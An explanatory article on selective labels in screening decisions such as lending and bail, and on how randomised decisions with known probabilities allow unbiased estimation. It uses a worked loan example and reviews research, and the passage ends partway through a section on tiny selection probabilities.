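# Randomised decisions and contextual bandits for unbiased estimation in high-stakes screening

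## Why screening decisions hide the outcomes they depend on

Banks, courts, tax authorities, customs services and employers use predictions about each person to make screening decisions about whom to lend to, release, audit, search or interview. Good predictions need records of how earlier cases turned out. But a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a customs officer learns whether a traveller carries contraband only by searching. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes can be recorded. One remedy is to randomise some decisions, with probabilities that the institution sets in advance. Contextual bandits are algorithms that choose an action for each person and learn only from the result of that action. They are designed to collect the missing evidence while still making good decisions.

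*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using "label" in the machine-learning sense of a recorded outcome from which a model learns. In its bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of defendants. A review, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), points out that earlier bail decisions censor the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, find the same problem in credit and health care. They warn that accuracy figures computed from observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most, for instance if the defendants whom judges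 detained would not have reoffended.

### A lender and three groups of applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender can use their application forms to sort them into three groups. Each default costs the lender 100, and each repaid loan earns it 15.

| Group | Applicants | Default rate | Defaults if all get loans | Result per loan | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
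| A | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | +9.25 | +55,500 |
| B | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | −8.00 | −24,000 |
| C | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | −42.50 | −42,500 |
| All | 10,000 | 14% | 1,400 | −1.10 | −11,000 |

Lending to someone with default probability p is profitable when 15(1 − p) exceeds 100p, so p must be below 15/115, or about 13%. A lender that approves only group A makes 6,000 loans and records 300 defaults, a rate of 5%. The true default rate among all applicants is 14%.

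On these figures the lender has the right policy, since lending to B or C would lose money. But it cannot tell that from its own records. If group B's true default rate were 10%, each loan to B would earn 3.50 on average, the lender would be forgoing 10,500, and the default rate across all applicants would be 11%. The lender's records would still show 6,000 loans and 300 defaults.

### Policies, overlap and missing data

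Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, define a policy as a rule that takes a person's recorded features and returns a probability for each possible decision. The probability that the policy selects a given person, π(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x), is that person's selection probability, which statisticians also call the propensity. Here X stands for the features, and D = 1 means that the lender grants the loan, the officer searches the person or the judge releases the defendant. The lender in the example has selection probabilities of 1 for group A and 0 for groups B and C. Any scorecard with a fixed cut-off also gives each person a selection probability of either 0 or 1.

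The usual statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples depend on overlap, or positivity, the condition that every kind of person has some chance of receiving the decision that reveals the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this condition rarely holds under selective labels, because the people whom experts find easiest to judge never receive that decision. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants can make predictions about such people only by extrapolating. A probability slightly above zero satisfies the condition but may still leave too few cases to learn from.

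An estimate is unbiased if its average over repetitions of the random selection equals the true value. If the lender drew 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants by lottery and lent to all of them, one draw might show a default rate of 13% and another 15%, but the average over all possible draws would be 14%. The 5% that the lender observes in group A is a biased estimate of that 14%. Lending to another 60,000 people from group A would narrow the margin of error without removing the bias.

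How much trouble missing outcomes cause depends on why they are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard classification of missing data to loans. Here y is whether the applicant would default, and a = 1 if the lender observes y.

- Outcomes are missing completely at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a). A pure lottery for loans has this effect.
- They are missing at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X): whether the lender sees the outcome depends only on the recorded features, and among people with the same features the outcome itself makes no difference. A lender that always follows one documented scorecard is in this position.
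- They are missing not at random if the outcome still makes a difference after one accounts for the features, usually because somebody acted on information that the record lacks. Kozodoi and colleagues give the case of staff who reject an applicant over a court judgment that the scorecard does not include.

The last case can badly mislead a lender. Suppose a loan officer interviews the applicants in group B and approves the 500 who impress her. They default at 10%, while the 2,500 she turns down would have defaulted at 22%, so the group's overall rate is still 20%. The lender's records now show a default rate of 10% for group B, well below break-even. If the lender then approves all of group B automatically, it loses an average of 8 per loan.

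Outcomes can be missing at random even when whole groups have no observed outcomes. The lender that approves only group A meets this condition, because group membership alone decides who gets a loan, but it has no data on B or C. Missing at random means that observed and unobserved people with the same features are alike. Overlap is the separate condition that some people with each set of features are observed. An estimate for the whole population needs both, unless the analyst adds further assumptions, and Liu and colleagues assume both before they derive exact estimates. Random selection with known, non-zero probabilities for everyone ensures both by design.

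### Decisions that reveal an outcome and decisions that create one

A search, an audit or a medical test reveals a fact that already exists. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood test for diabetes, where the clinic's decision does not affect whether the patient has the disease. The paper contrasts this with college admission, where the decision may change whether the applicant earns a degree. A rejected applicant may graduate from another college, so each applicant has two potential outcomes, one for each decision, and nobody can observe both.

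Lending, hiring and pretrial release hide outcomes in the same way as college admission. An applicant the bank refuses cannot repay or default on a loan, and a defendant held in jail cannot skip a court date. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this setting "selective opportunity". The institution wants to know what would happen if it granted the opportunity, but it records outcomes only for the people who received it.

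The distinction affects what randomising does to people. Customs officers already search travellers who look suspicious, so adding chance mostly means searching travellers who look innocent and usually are. Those travellers are burdened and get nothing in return. A lender already lends to applicants who look safe, so adding chance mostly means lending to applicants who look risky. Those applicants get a loan they wanted, and the lender bears much of the risk, though borrowers who default also suffer.

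Screening data can look complete when missing outcomes are filled in with assumptions. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data sets in which researchers count every untested patient as healthy. Doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease, and a model trained on such records may recommend testing women even less. A customs service makes the same mistake if it assumes that every unsearched traveller carried no contraband. Some lenders make the opposite mistake and treat every refused applicant as a defaulter.

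Some screening decisions affect both whether an outcome is recorded and the outcome itself. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania receives over 15,000 calls a year on its child maltreatment hotline, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. In the county data that De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed, placements outside the home appear only for investigated calls. An investigation can uncover past abuse, and it can also change what happens to the child afterwards.

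### The self-confirming loop

A lender that approves too many applicants learns of its mistake when they default, but a lender that wrongly refuses a group never sees the repayments that would reveal its error. Retraining the model on new data does not help, because the new data also come only from the kinds of applicants the lender already approves.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a system that, in each period, trains a model on the available outcomes, approves everyone who scores above a threshold, and adds the approved people's outcomes to the training data. In one run, the starting data included no successful members of a group that made up 15% of the population, and the system approved nobody from that group in any period.

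Chien and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one (0.5 is no better than chance). The system's AUC was 0.811 on the data it had collected but 0.660 on an unbiased sample. A second system, which started from representative data, scored 0.795 on its own data and 0.756 on an unbiased sample. Anyone who compared the two systems on the data each had collected would have picked the worse one. Tightening the approval criteria once, in the first period, produced the same pattern. The researchers designed these simulations to exhibit the effect, so the results show that the feedback loop can occur and stay hidden, but not how often it does.

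Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if an existing cut-off excludes a group that would repay often enough to be worth lending to, a new cut-off that looks optimal on the accepted cases can continue to exclude that group. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), extends this to sequences of cut-off rules, which in certain situations never reach the best rule even though it is itself a cut-off. The thesis proposes giving people at every possible score a non-zero probability of acceptance. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes a more cautious approach, in which a lender approves a few applicants below its threshold but nobody below a second, lower limit. This caps the losses, but the lender still doesn't observe whether applicants under the lower limit would repay.

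In consumer credit, some people cannot get a loan without a credit history and cannot build a history without a loan. Chien and colleagues put their number at about 26 million in the United States, a figure from a 2015 report by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB (2025) has since corrected that figure. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Insights from the CFPB's Latest Report on Credit Invisibility* (2025), 13.5 million adults had no credit record in December 2010, and about 7 million, or 2.7% of adults, had none in December 2020. The correction for 2010 barely changes the total number of people without a score, because the CFPB found an almost equal increase in the number who had a record but no score.

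The loop also makes any model look better than it is when a lender tests it on its own past customers. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a scorecard tested on previously accepted applicants appeared to let through about 1.4% bad loans, when the true figure among new applicants was about 21%. The simulated population was harsh, with only 30% of applicants being good risks, but they also had real data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 66% of the 1,967 it had approved at random.

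Those figures do not mean that Monedo was refusing the wrong people. It had accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, and a rough calculation from that range suggests that between 73% and 84% of the loans it refused would have gone bad. Its ordinary records were misleading about the level of risk among all applicants.

### Three things one might want to estimate

The simplest target is the average outcome rate, 14% in the example. A modest lottery is enough to estimate it.

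Estimating each person's outcome probability, here the separate rates of 5%, 20% and 50%, is harder. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model trained on selected cases learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the outcome rate among selected people with given features, but the decision requires P(Y | X), the rate among everyone with those features. For group B, the first is the loan officer's 10% and the second is the true 20%. Random selection removes this difference, but a lottery of 1,000 loans would include only about 100 people from group C, and far fewer from any finer category.

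Kilbertus and colleagues write the performance of a new policy as the average over all applicants of π(x)(P(repay | x) − c), where c is the break-even repayment rate, 87% in the example. Individual errors matter less for this average if they cancel out, but estimating it requires outcomes for the kinds of people the new policy would select. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes lacking some of these outcomes as a consultant to a microlending company. The model was easy to check when it rejected someone the company's loan officers had approved, because that loan had a repayment record, but there was no such record when it would have approved someone they had refused.

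The lender in the example is in the same position. It can calculate from its books what would have happened if it had refused part of group A. But lending to group B as well could bring anything from a loss of 300,000 to a gain of 45,000, and the books can't narrow that range. D'Amour adds that bad loans hurt the lender and show up in its accounts, while refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant and goes unrecorded.

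### When the recorded outcome is itself wrong

All of this concerns sample bias, in which the recorded outcomes are correct but come from an unrepresentative group. Label bias is a separate problem, which Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) define in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest. It occurs, for example, when a court uses arrests as a proxy for crimes or a hospital uses past spending as a proxy for medical need.

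Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two hypothetical people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police. A model that includes neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for this person but wrongly imply more future crime, so adding the feature improves the prediction of arrest and worsens the prediction of offending. The researchers prove the general condition under which this happens, though in their criminal justice case study they had to simulate the true offences, since nobody observes them.

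Random selection does not remove label bias. A court that released defendants by lottery would get an unbiased estimate of the re-arrest rate, but that rate would still reflect the pattern of policing. Suppose the lender records a default whenever a borrower falls three months behind, and half of the group B borrowers it records as defaulting eventually pay in full. Lending by lottery would give it an unbiased estimate of group B's recorded default rate, 20%. It would therefore refuse the group, although it would lose the 100 on only 10% of those borrowers. Lending to more people at random would not correct the mistake. The lender would have to follow borrowers for longer or record a different outcome.

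## What can be estimated without randomising

Institutions that do not randomise still hold years of records, and statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes from them in several ways. Each method relies on an assumption. Some of these assumptions are reasonable in some settings, but institutions can rarely check them from the records alone.

### Extrapolation and reweighting

The simplest method is to train a model on approved applicants and apply it to everyone. Suppose the lender in the example sorts group A by credit score into two halves of 3,000, which default at 3% and 7%. It wants to predict the rate for group B, which is one step further down the scale. If risk rises in a straight line, group B will default at 11%, which is below the break-even rate of 13%, so the lender should approve it. If the log-odds of default rise in a straight line, as logistic regression assumes, the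 prediction is 15.5% and the lender should refuse. A decision tree cannot extrapolate beyond its training data, so it gives group B the same 7% as the riskier half of group A. All three models fit the lender's records perfectly, but they all underestimate group B's true default rate, which is 20%.

Reweighting keeps the observed outcomes and changes how much each one counts. An approved applicant with features X gets the weight w(X) = p(X) / p(X | approved), the share of people with those features among all applicants divided by their share among approved applicants. Group A makes up 60% of all applicants and 100% of approved ones, so each of its approved members gets a weight of 0.6. Because these weights are all equal, the estimated default rate stays at 5%. For group B, the formula divides 0.3 by 0, and there are no observed outcomes to reweight. Group C has the same problem. Making more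 loans to group A would not allow reweighting to estimate the default rates of the other two groups.

Estimating group B's default rate requires both some approved applicants from the group and outcomes that are missing at random. If we reweight the 500 applicants whom the loan officer approved after interviews so that each represents six applicants, the group's estimated default rate is 10%, half the true rate.

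De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a substitute for overlap in cases where experts nearly always make the same choice. They fit a model of the experts' decisions, find the cases with an estimated selection probability below 5%, and fill in the outcome the experts evidently expected. In the Allegheny County hotline data this made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the call workers had confidently dismissed only a few calls. The method assumes that experts who agree are right. Our lender always refuses group B, so the method would record all 3,000 group B applicants as defaulters, although 2,400 would have repaid.

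### Modelling the hidden information

In 1979 James Heckman proposed a correction for cases like the loan officer's, where selection depends on information missing from the record. His model has two equations, one for whether the lender approves an applicant and one for the outcome. Each has an error term for everything the recorded features leave out, and the model estimates the correlation between the two error terms. If approved applicants whose features made approval unlikely default less often than those features suggest, refused applicants probably default more often than their features suggest, and the model raises their predicted risk.

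The usual version assumes that the error terms follow a joint normal distribution, which nobody can fully check without outcomes for refused applicants. The model works much better with a variable that affects approval but not repayment, such as which officer handled the file. Without one, the correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Calabrese, Osmetti and Zanin (2024), in *Sample selection bias in non-traditional lending*, use copulas, which link the two equations through a chosen form of dependence. They designed their version for peer-to-peer lending platforms, which accept few applicants and record few defaults.

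Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender whose staff overrule the scorecard using a feature it does not include. The Heckman model beat the researchers' own method only when staff overruled more than about 20% of decisions. It did very badly when overrides were few, which they attribute to the strong correlation between approval and default when an accurate scorecard makes nearly all the decisions. A lender would therefore need to know how much its staff rely on information outside the scorecard to choose between the methods.

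### Reject inference

Lenders can also guess the repayment outcomes of refused applicants and add them to the training data, which is known as reject inference. The crudest method counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Others use credit bureau ratings, or score refused applicants with the existing model and label those above a certain score as defaulters (hard cut-off augmentation). Parcelling divides refused applicants into bands by score and labels a proportion of each band as defaulters. The analyst can set that proportion higher than the default rate among accepted applicants with similar scores. The result is right only if the analyst already knows how much riskier the refused applicants are.

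Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more selective version called bias-aware self-learning. It first drops the refused applicants least like past borrowers, since a model trained on borrowers is unreliable for them. A simple logistic regression then scores a random sample of the rest. The method labels only the applicants with the most extreme scores, and labels more of them bad than good because refused applicants are riskier on average. It then trains a stronger model on the expanded training data and repeats the process until performance stops improving.

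Labelling refused applicants with guessed outcomes does not remove the bias. In the researchers' simulations, the best scorecards on most measures came from labelling only about 9% of refused applicants. Labelling all of them made the training data resemble the whole applicant population, but the wrong guesses often did more harm than the bias had. A similar self-training method in *Combating Sampling Bias* (2022) raised approval rates by up to 8.8% at a similar default rate, and early results from a deployed model supported this finding. Such gains show that a lender can make somewhat better decisions this way, but they don't provide an unbiased estimate of how refused applicants would have repaid.

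### A test against 1,967 random loans

Few studies have been able to check these methods against outcomes in a random sample of applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample because Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants for its loans in Spain without scoring them. The bad rate in that sample was 66%, compared with 39% among the 39,579 loans accepted in the normal way. The data cover 2013 to 2019 and also include 18,047 rejected applications, with 2,409 features for each applicant.

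The 18,047 rejections can't be all of Monedo's refusals. The company accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, but accepted loans make up 69% of the scored applications in the data. If 69% had been the real acceptance rate, the refused applicants would have needed an impossible bad rate of about 125% to produce the 66% bad rate in the random sample. The missing refusals matter because the researchers' simulations showed that methods combining accepted and refused applicants need the two groups in realistic proportions.

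Their first experiment tested ways of predicting how a scorecard would perform on all applicants. They trained scorecards on accepted loans, estimated their performance with each method, and compared the estimates with performance on the random sample. One method ignored refused applicants, another reweighted the accepted ones, and a third adapted doubly robust estimation, which combines weights with predicted outcomes. The researchers' own method, Bayesian evaluation, uses an earlier scorecard to estimate each refused applicant's probability of default, draws a good or bad outcome at random with that probability, and measures the new scorecard on accepted and refused applicants together. It averages the results over many draws.

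The table gives each method's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical error. The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and the partial AUC covers only the range that matters to a selective lender. The last column shows the error for the bad rate among applicants the scorecard would approve at acceptance rates of 20% to 40%.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in partial AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate among approved (percentage points) |
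|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 3.56 |
| Reweighting | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 3.15 |
| Doubly robust (adapted) | n/a | n/a | 0.051 | 11.67 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 1.30 |

Reweighting was hardly better than making no correction. The doubly robust method was the worst on both measures it could estimate, which the researchers blame on the lack of any outcomes for refused applicants and the difficulty of predicting outcomes from so many features. Bayesian evaluation was clearly the best, but it depended on the earlier scorecard making reasonably good predictions for refused applicants. If the lender in our example used the straight-line predictions of 11% for group B and 15% for group C, it would estimate the overall default rate at 7.8%, which is better than 5% but still far from 14%.

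The second experiment asked whether correcting the training data produces better scorecards. The researchers again measured the results on the random sample.

| Training method | AUC | Bad rate among approved |
|---|---|---|
| Count all refused applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Autoencoder (a neural network that recodes the features to reduce bias) | 0.730 | 30.6% |
| Bivariate probit (a Heckman-type model for yes-or-no outcomes) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
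| Credit bureau ratings | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine corrections ranked above ignoring refused applicants when the researchers averaged across all their measures. Their own method would have saved the lender about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, and reweighting about 4. In the version published in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2025, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that self-learning raises returns by up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent and Bayesian evaluation by up to 5.76 cents, because better forecasts let a lender choose a better acceptance rate. They based these estimates on typical loan sizes and interest rates in American consumer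 lending, not on Monedo's actual profits.

Without the random sample, the researchers would have had several conflicting estimates of each scorecard's performance, no way to tell which was right, and no good evidence that their own method worked. A careful analyst might well have chosen the doubly robust estimate, since in theory it is correct if either its weights or its predictions are. Most studies of reject inference have instead tested on accepted loans that the model has not seen, a practice Kozodoi and colleagues call misleading. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents their fairness as well as their accuracy.

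### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Differences in leniency between human decision-makers are another source of evidence. If cases reach them more or less at random, the lenient ones reveal outcomes that strict ones would have left unobserved.

Suppose 2,000 applications from group B go at random to two loan officers, 1,000 to each. The lenient officer approves 600, of whom 90 default. The strict officer approves 300, of whom 36 default. The lender wants to know whether a model would do better than the strict officer.

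*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method for this called contraction. The analyst takes the lenient officer's 600 loans, ranks them by the model's predicted risk, and removes the riskiest until 300 remain. If 27 of those 300 defaulted, a lender using the model would have made as many loans as the strict officer, with 9 fewer defaults. Both officers saw the same mix of applicants, and the lender knows the outcome of every loan in the comparison, so it doesn't have to guess whether refused applicants would have defaulted. The paper applied the method to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

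Contraction can only estimate outcomes for a model that is stricter than the most lenient decision-maker. It can also overstate the model's performance, because it tests the model only on applicants whom the lenient officer approved. Used alone, the model would approve some of the 400 applicants she refused, and she may have refused them for good reasons that the model can't detect.

Comparing the same two officers can also show whether the lender should approve more or fewer loans. The lenient officer made 300 more loans than the strict one and had 54 more defaults, so 18% of the additional borrowers defaulted. At that rate the lender loses 5.70 on each additional loan, so it should ask the lenient officer to approve fewer. Economists call this an instrumental variable design, with the officer as the instrument. It requires random assignment and assumes that the officer affects repayment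 only by approving or refusing the loan. It also assumes monotonicity, meaning that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves.

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used the quasi-random assignment of loan examiners to measure how profitable marginal applicants were. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, marginal applicants from different groups should be equally profitable. The researchers found significant bias against immigrant and older applicants by the firm's preferred measure of long-run profit, but none by the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate examiners. They concluded that the examiners' incentives had caused the bias. They also found that a decision rule based on machine-learning predictions of long-run profit could raise profits and eliminate the bias.

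Monotonicity is the assumption most likely to cause trouble, because decision-makers differ in skill as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example of three hypothetical judges deciding negligence cases. The judge who finds liability most often, in 59% of cases, is also the most accurate and wrongly finds only 5% of careful people liable. The judge who finds it least often, in 51% of cases, wrongly finds 45% of them liable, so a careful person is safer with the judge who finds liability more often.

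A similar mistake is possible in lending. If the strict officer were a poor judge of applicants and 84 of her 300 borrowers had defaulted, the lenient officer would have only 6 more defaults on 300 more loans. The lender would conclude that marginal applicants default at 2% and start approving far too many of them. *Leniency Designs*, by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, is a step-by-step guide to studies that compare decision-makers in this way. It includes checks for random assignment and for a weaker form of monotonicity that needs to hold only on average.

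Even a sound design estimates the default rate of marginal applicants (18% in the example), which may differ from that of the whole group (20%). Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that the same calculation gives the rate for the whole group only under an extra condition. Roughly, the hidden features that make approval depend more on which officer decides must be uncorrelated with default risk. They think this condition will often be implausible, and give bounds for when it fails.

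### Bounds when nothing more is assumed

A lender that makes no assumptions about refused applicants can still consider the best and worst cases. If everyone in groups B and C would have repaid, the overall default rate in the example is 3%. If they would all have defaulted, it is 43%. The lender could narrow this range slightly by assuming that B and C are at least as risky as A, which raises the lower limit to 5%.

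Differences between officers can narrow the range further. The lenient officer's records put group B's default rate between 9%, if all 400 applicants she refused would have repaid, and 49%, if they would all have defaulted. The strict officer's records give a range of 3.6% to 73.6%. The two officers saw the same kinds of applicants, so the true rate must lie within both ranges, between 9% and 49%. Chen and colleagues prove that the data cannot narrow such a range further without more assumptions.

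They also tested their methods on 10,459 real home loans with known outcomes, using ten simulated loan officers to hide some of the outcomes. Reweighting by recorded features did no better than training on the observed loans alone. A classifier designed to do well across the whole range of possible outcomes was more accurate than one that used the exact formula, even when the formula's extra condition held. They suggest this is because the formula requires estimating a ratio, and such estimates are often unstable.

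Liu and colleagues study the trade-off between a decision rule's accuracy and its fairness to two groups. If outcomes are missing at random and overlap holds, the data determine the best available trade-offs exactly, whichever measures of accuracy and fairness the analyst chooses. If selection may depend on what they call "soft information", such as unrecorded interviews or documents, the data determine only a range. The result about a range covers only yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the share of correct decisions and fairness by the difference between the groups' selection rates. That difference is still known exactly, since it depends only on decisions.

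Bounds can still sometimes prove that an existing rule is bad. Liu and colleagues show that the analyst only needs to check the case most favourable to the rule, in which every missing outcome turns out as the rule predicted. Suppose a lender's scorecard rejects everyone in group B, but staff approved 2,000 of them anyway, of whom 300 defaulted, and refused the other 1,000. Even if all 1,000 would have defaulted, refusing everyone would be wrong for 1,700 applicants and approving everyone would be wrong for 1,300. Approving everyone is therefore more accurate whatever the 1,000 would have done. Accuracy is a poor guide for the lender, however, because a default costs it 100 and a repaid loan earns only 15. In the same scenario, it would lose 104,500 by approving everyone.

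The test also requires observed outcomes, both good and bad, for every kind of person, so a lender that refuses everyone in groups B and C can't use it. The most favourable assumption for that policy is that all 4,000 people in those groups would have defaulted, which would make every refusal correct.

### When existing records are enough

The main argument for these methods is that they use variation that already exists. Loan officers and judges disagree, and their past decisions are on file, often for far more cases than any institution would be willing to decide by lottery. Sometimes these records are enough to estimate the quantity that matters. A lender deciding whether to approve slightly more or slightly fewer applicants needs the default rate at the margin, which it can estimate by comparing officers. A court can use contraction to find out whether a model could release the same share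 of defendants as its stricter judges with less reoffending. The methods are also improving. D'Amour describes recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that replaces some of the field's rules of thumb with formal estimators, tested on real criminal justice decisions.

Natural variation between decision-makers provides no information about people they all refuse. If no officer lends to group C, comparing officers does not show how its members would repay. Automation makes this worse, because a single scorecard with a fixed cut-off treats everyone with the same features identically. Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so it had no lenient and strict officers to compare.

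## Randomising with known probabilities

A lender that has never lent to a group can collect the missing repayment data by approving some applicants by lottery. Suppose the lender in the example keeps approving everyone in group A and gives each applicant in groups B and C a 10% chance of a loan. On average, it makes 300 loans to group B and 100 to group C, in addition to its usual 6,000. About 300 borrowers from A, 60 from B and 50 from C default, which is 410 of the 6,400 borrowers, or 6.4%. This is less than half the true rate of 14% because nearly all the borrowers still come from group A.

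The lender can correct for this because it chose the approval probabilities. Applicants from B and C had a one in ten chance of getting a loan, so each one who got a loan represents ten who applied. Counting those 110 defaults ten times each and group A's 300 once gives 1,400 defaults among 10,000 applicants, or 14%. This method, called inverse probability weighting, divides each observed outcome by that person's selection probability.

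### Why the weighted estimate is unbiased

Horvitz and Thompson published the general method in 1952, for samples in which some units are more likely to be selected than others. Statisticians call it the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, although *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (2021) credits Narain with first describing it in 1951.

Number the applicants from 1 to N. Let Yᵢ be 1 if applicant i would default on a loan and 0 otherwise. Let πᵢ be that applicant's selection probability, and let Dᵢ be 1 if the applicant gets a loan and 0 if not. The estimated default rate is

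μ̂ = (1/N) Σ DᵢYᵢ / πᵢ

Applicants without a loan contribute zero, so the lender never needs to know their outcomes. The proof treats Yᵢ and πᵢ as fixed, and only the draw is random. Dᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, so its average over repeated draws is πᵢ. Each term therefore averages πᵢYᵢ / πᵢ = Yᵢ, and the whole expression averages (1/N) ΣYᵢ, the true default rate. This holds exactly for any number of applicants. *Reweighting the RCT for generalization* (2022) proves the same result for the matching estimator in randomised trials.

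The proof makes no assumptions about why people default or what the application form leaves out. For example, the loan officer who interviews group B likes 500 applicants who would default at 10%, while the other 2,500 would default at 22%. Suppose the lender lets her set each person's probability of winning the loan lottery, and records it. She gives 50% to the people she likes and 4% to the rest. The lender makes 250 loans to the first set of applicants, with 25 defaults, and 100 to the second, with 22 defaults. The weights are one divided by each probability, or 2 and 25, so the estimate is 50 + 550 = 600 defaults among 3,000 people, or 20%, which is correct.

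If nobody had recorded the probabilities, an analyst would see only that 350 of the 3,000 got loans and 47 of them defaulted, and would put the group's default rate at 13%. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* distinguishes more generally between weighting by the actual probabilities, which is unbiased however the institution chose them, and weighting by probabilities estimated from recorded features, which works only if outcomes are missing at random.

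### How precise it is and what it costs

When the lender draws each applicant independently, the variance of Dᵢ is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the variance of the estimate is

Var(μ̂) = (1/N²) Σ Yᵢ² (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ

Group A adds nothing to the variance, because its members have a probability of 1 and the lender sees all their outcomes. Each of the 1,100 people in B and C who would default adds 0.9/0.1 = 9, for a total of 9,900. The square root is 99.5 defaults, so the standard error of the estimated rate is just under 1.0 percentage point. The lender doesn't know that there are 1,100 such people, but it can estimate the variance by applying the same weighting to the 110 defaults it has seen in B and C. Each contributes 0.9/0.1² = 90, which again gives 9,900. This variance estimate is also unbiased, as *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) points out.

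The formula treats these 10,000 applicants as the whole population. If the lender wants the default rate among future applicants of the same kind, the standard error rises slightly, to 1.05 points, because the 10,000 are themselves a sample.

The lender loses an average of 8 per loan to group B and 42.50 per loan to group C, so the lottery costs 300 × 8 + 100 × 42.50 = 6,650. That is 12% of the 55,500 the lender earns on group A. The 100 loans to group C account for almost two thirds of the cost. The table shows how cost and precision change with the odds. Its last column gives the standard error when the lender estimates the rate within each group separately, as explained below.

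| Chance of a loan for B and C | Extra loans | Cost | Share of group A's profit | Standard error, plain weights (points) | Standard error, separate groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 3,325 | 6% | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 400 | 6,650 | 12% | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 800 | 13,300 | 24% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 33,250 | 60% | 0.33 | 0.27 |

In this example the lottery only confirms that the lender was right to refuse group B. It puts the group's default rate at about 20%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, well above the break-even rate of 13%. The lender goes back to refusing the group, having lost 6,650. If the true rate had been 10%, the lottery would probably have shown that too. Lending to the whole group would then have earned 10,500 from the next 10,000 applicants, more than the lottery cost.

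### Zero and tiny probabilities

The estimator fails when some people have no chance of selection, and no adjustment to the formula can fix this, because the data contain no outcomes for them. Suppose the lender runs its lottery in group B but refuses everyone in group C. The weighted estimate averages 9% whether everyone in group C would repay or everyone would default, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 19%.

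The probabilities must be above zero for the people the lender wants to learn about. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) state in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that evaluating a new policy requires data from a policy that had some chance of making each choice the new one might make. A lender that is considering loans to B but would never consider C can leave C out of the lottery.

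A tiny probability satisfies the condition but can produce useless estimates. Suppose group C has 1,000 members, 500 of whom would default, and the lender gives each member a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loan. Each borrower's outcome then counts a thousand times. There is a 61% chance that the lottery selects nobody who defaults, and the estimate is zero. There is a 30% chance that it selects one, and the estimate is 1,000 defaults, which is everyone in the group. There is a 9% chance that it selects two or more, and the estimate is at least 2,000, which is impossible. The average over all draws is 500, the right answer, but each individual estimate is off by at least 500.

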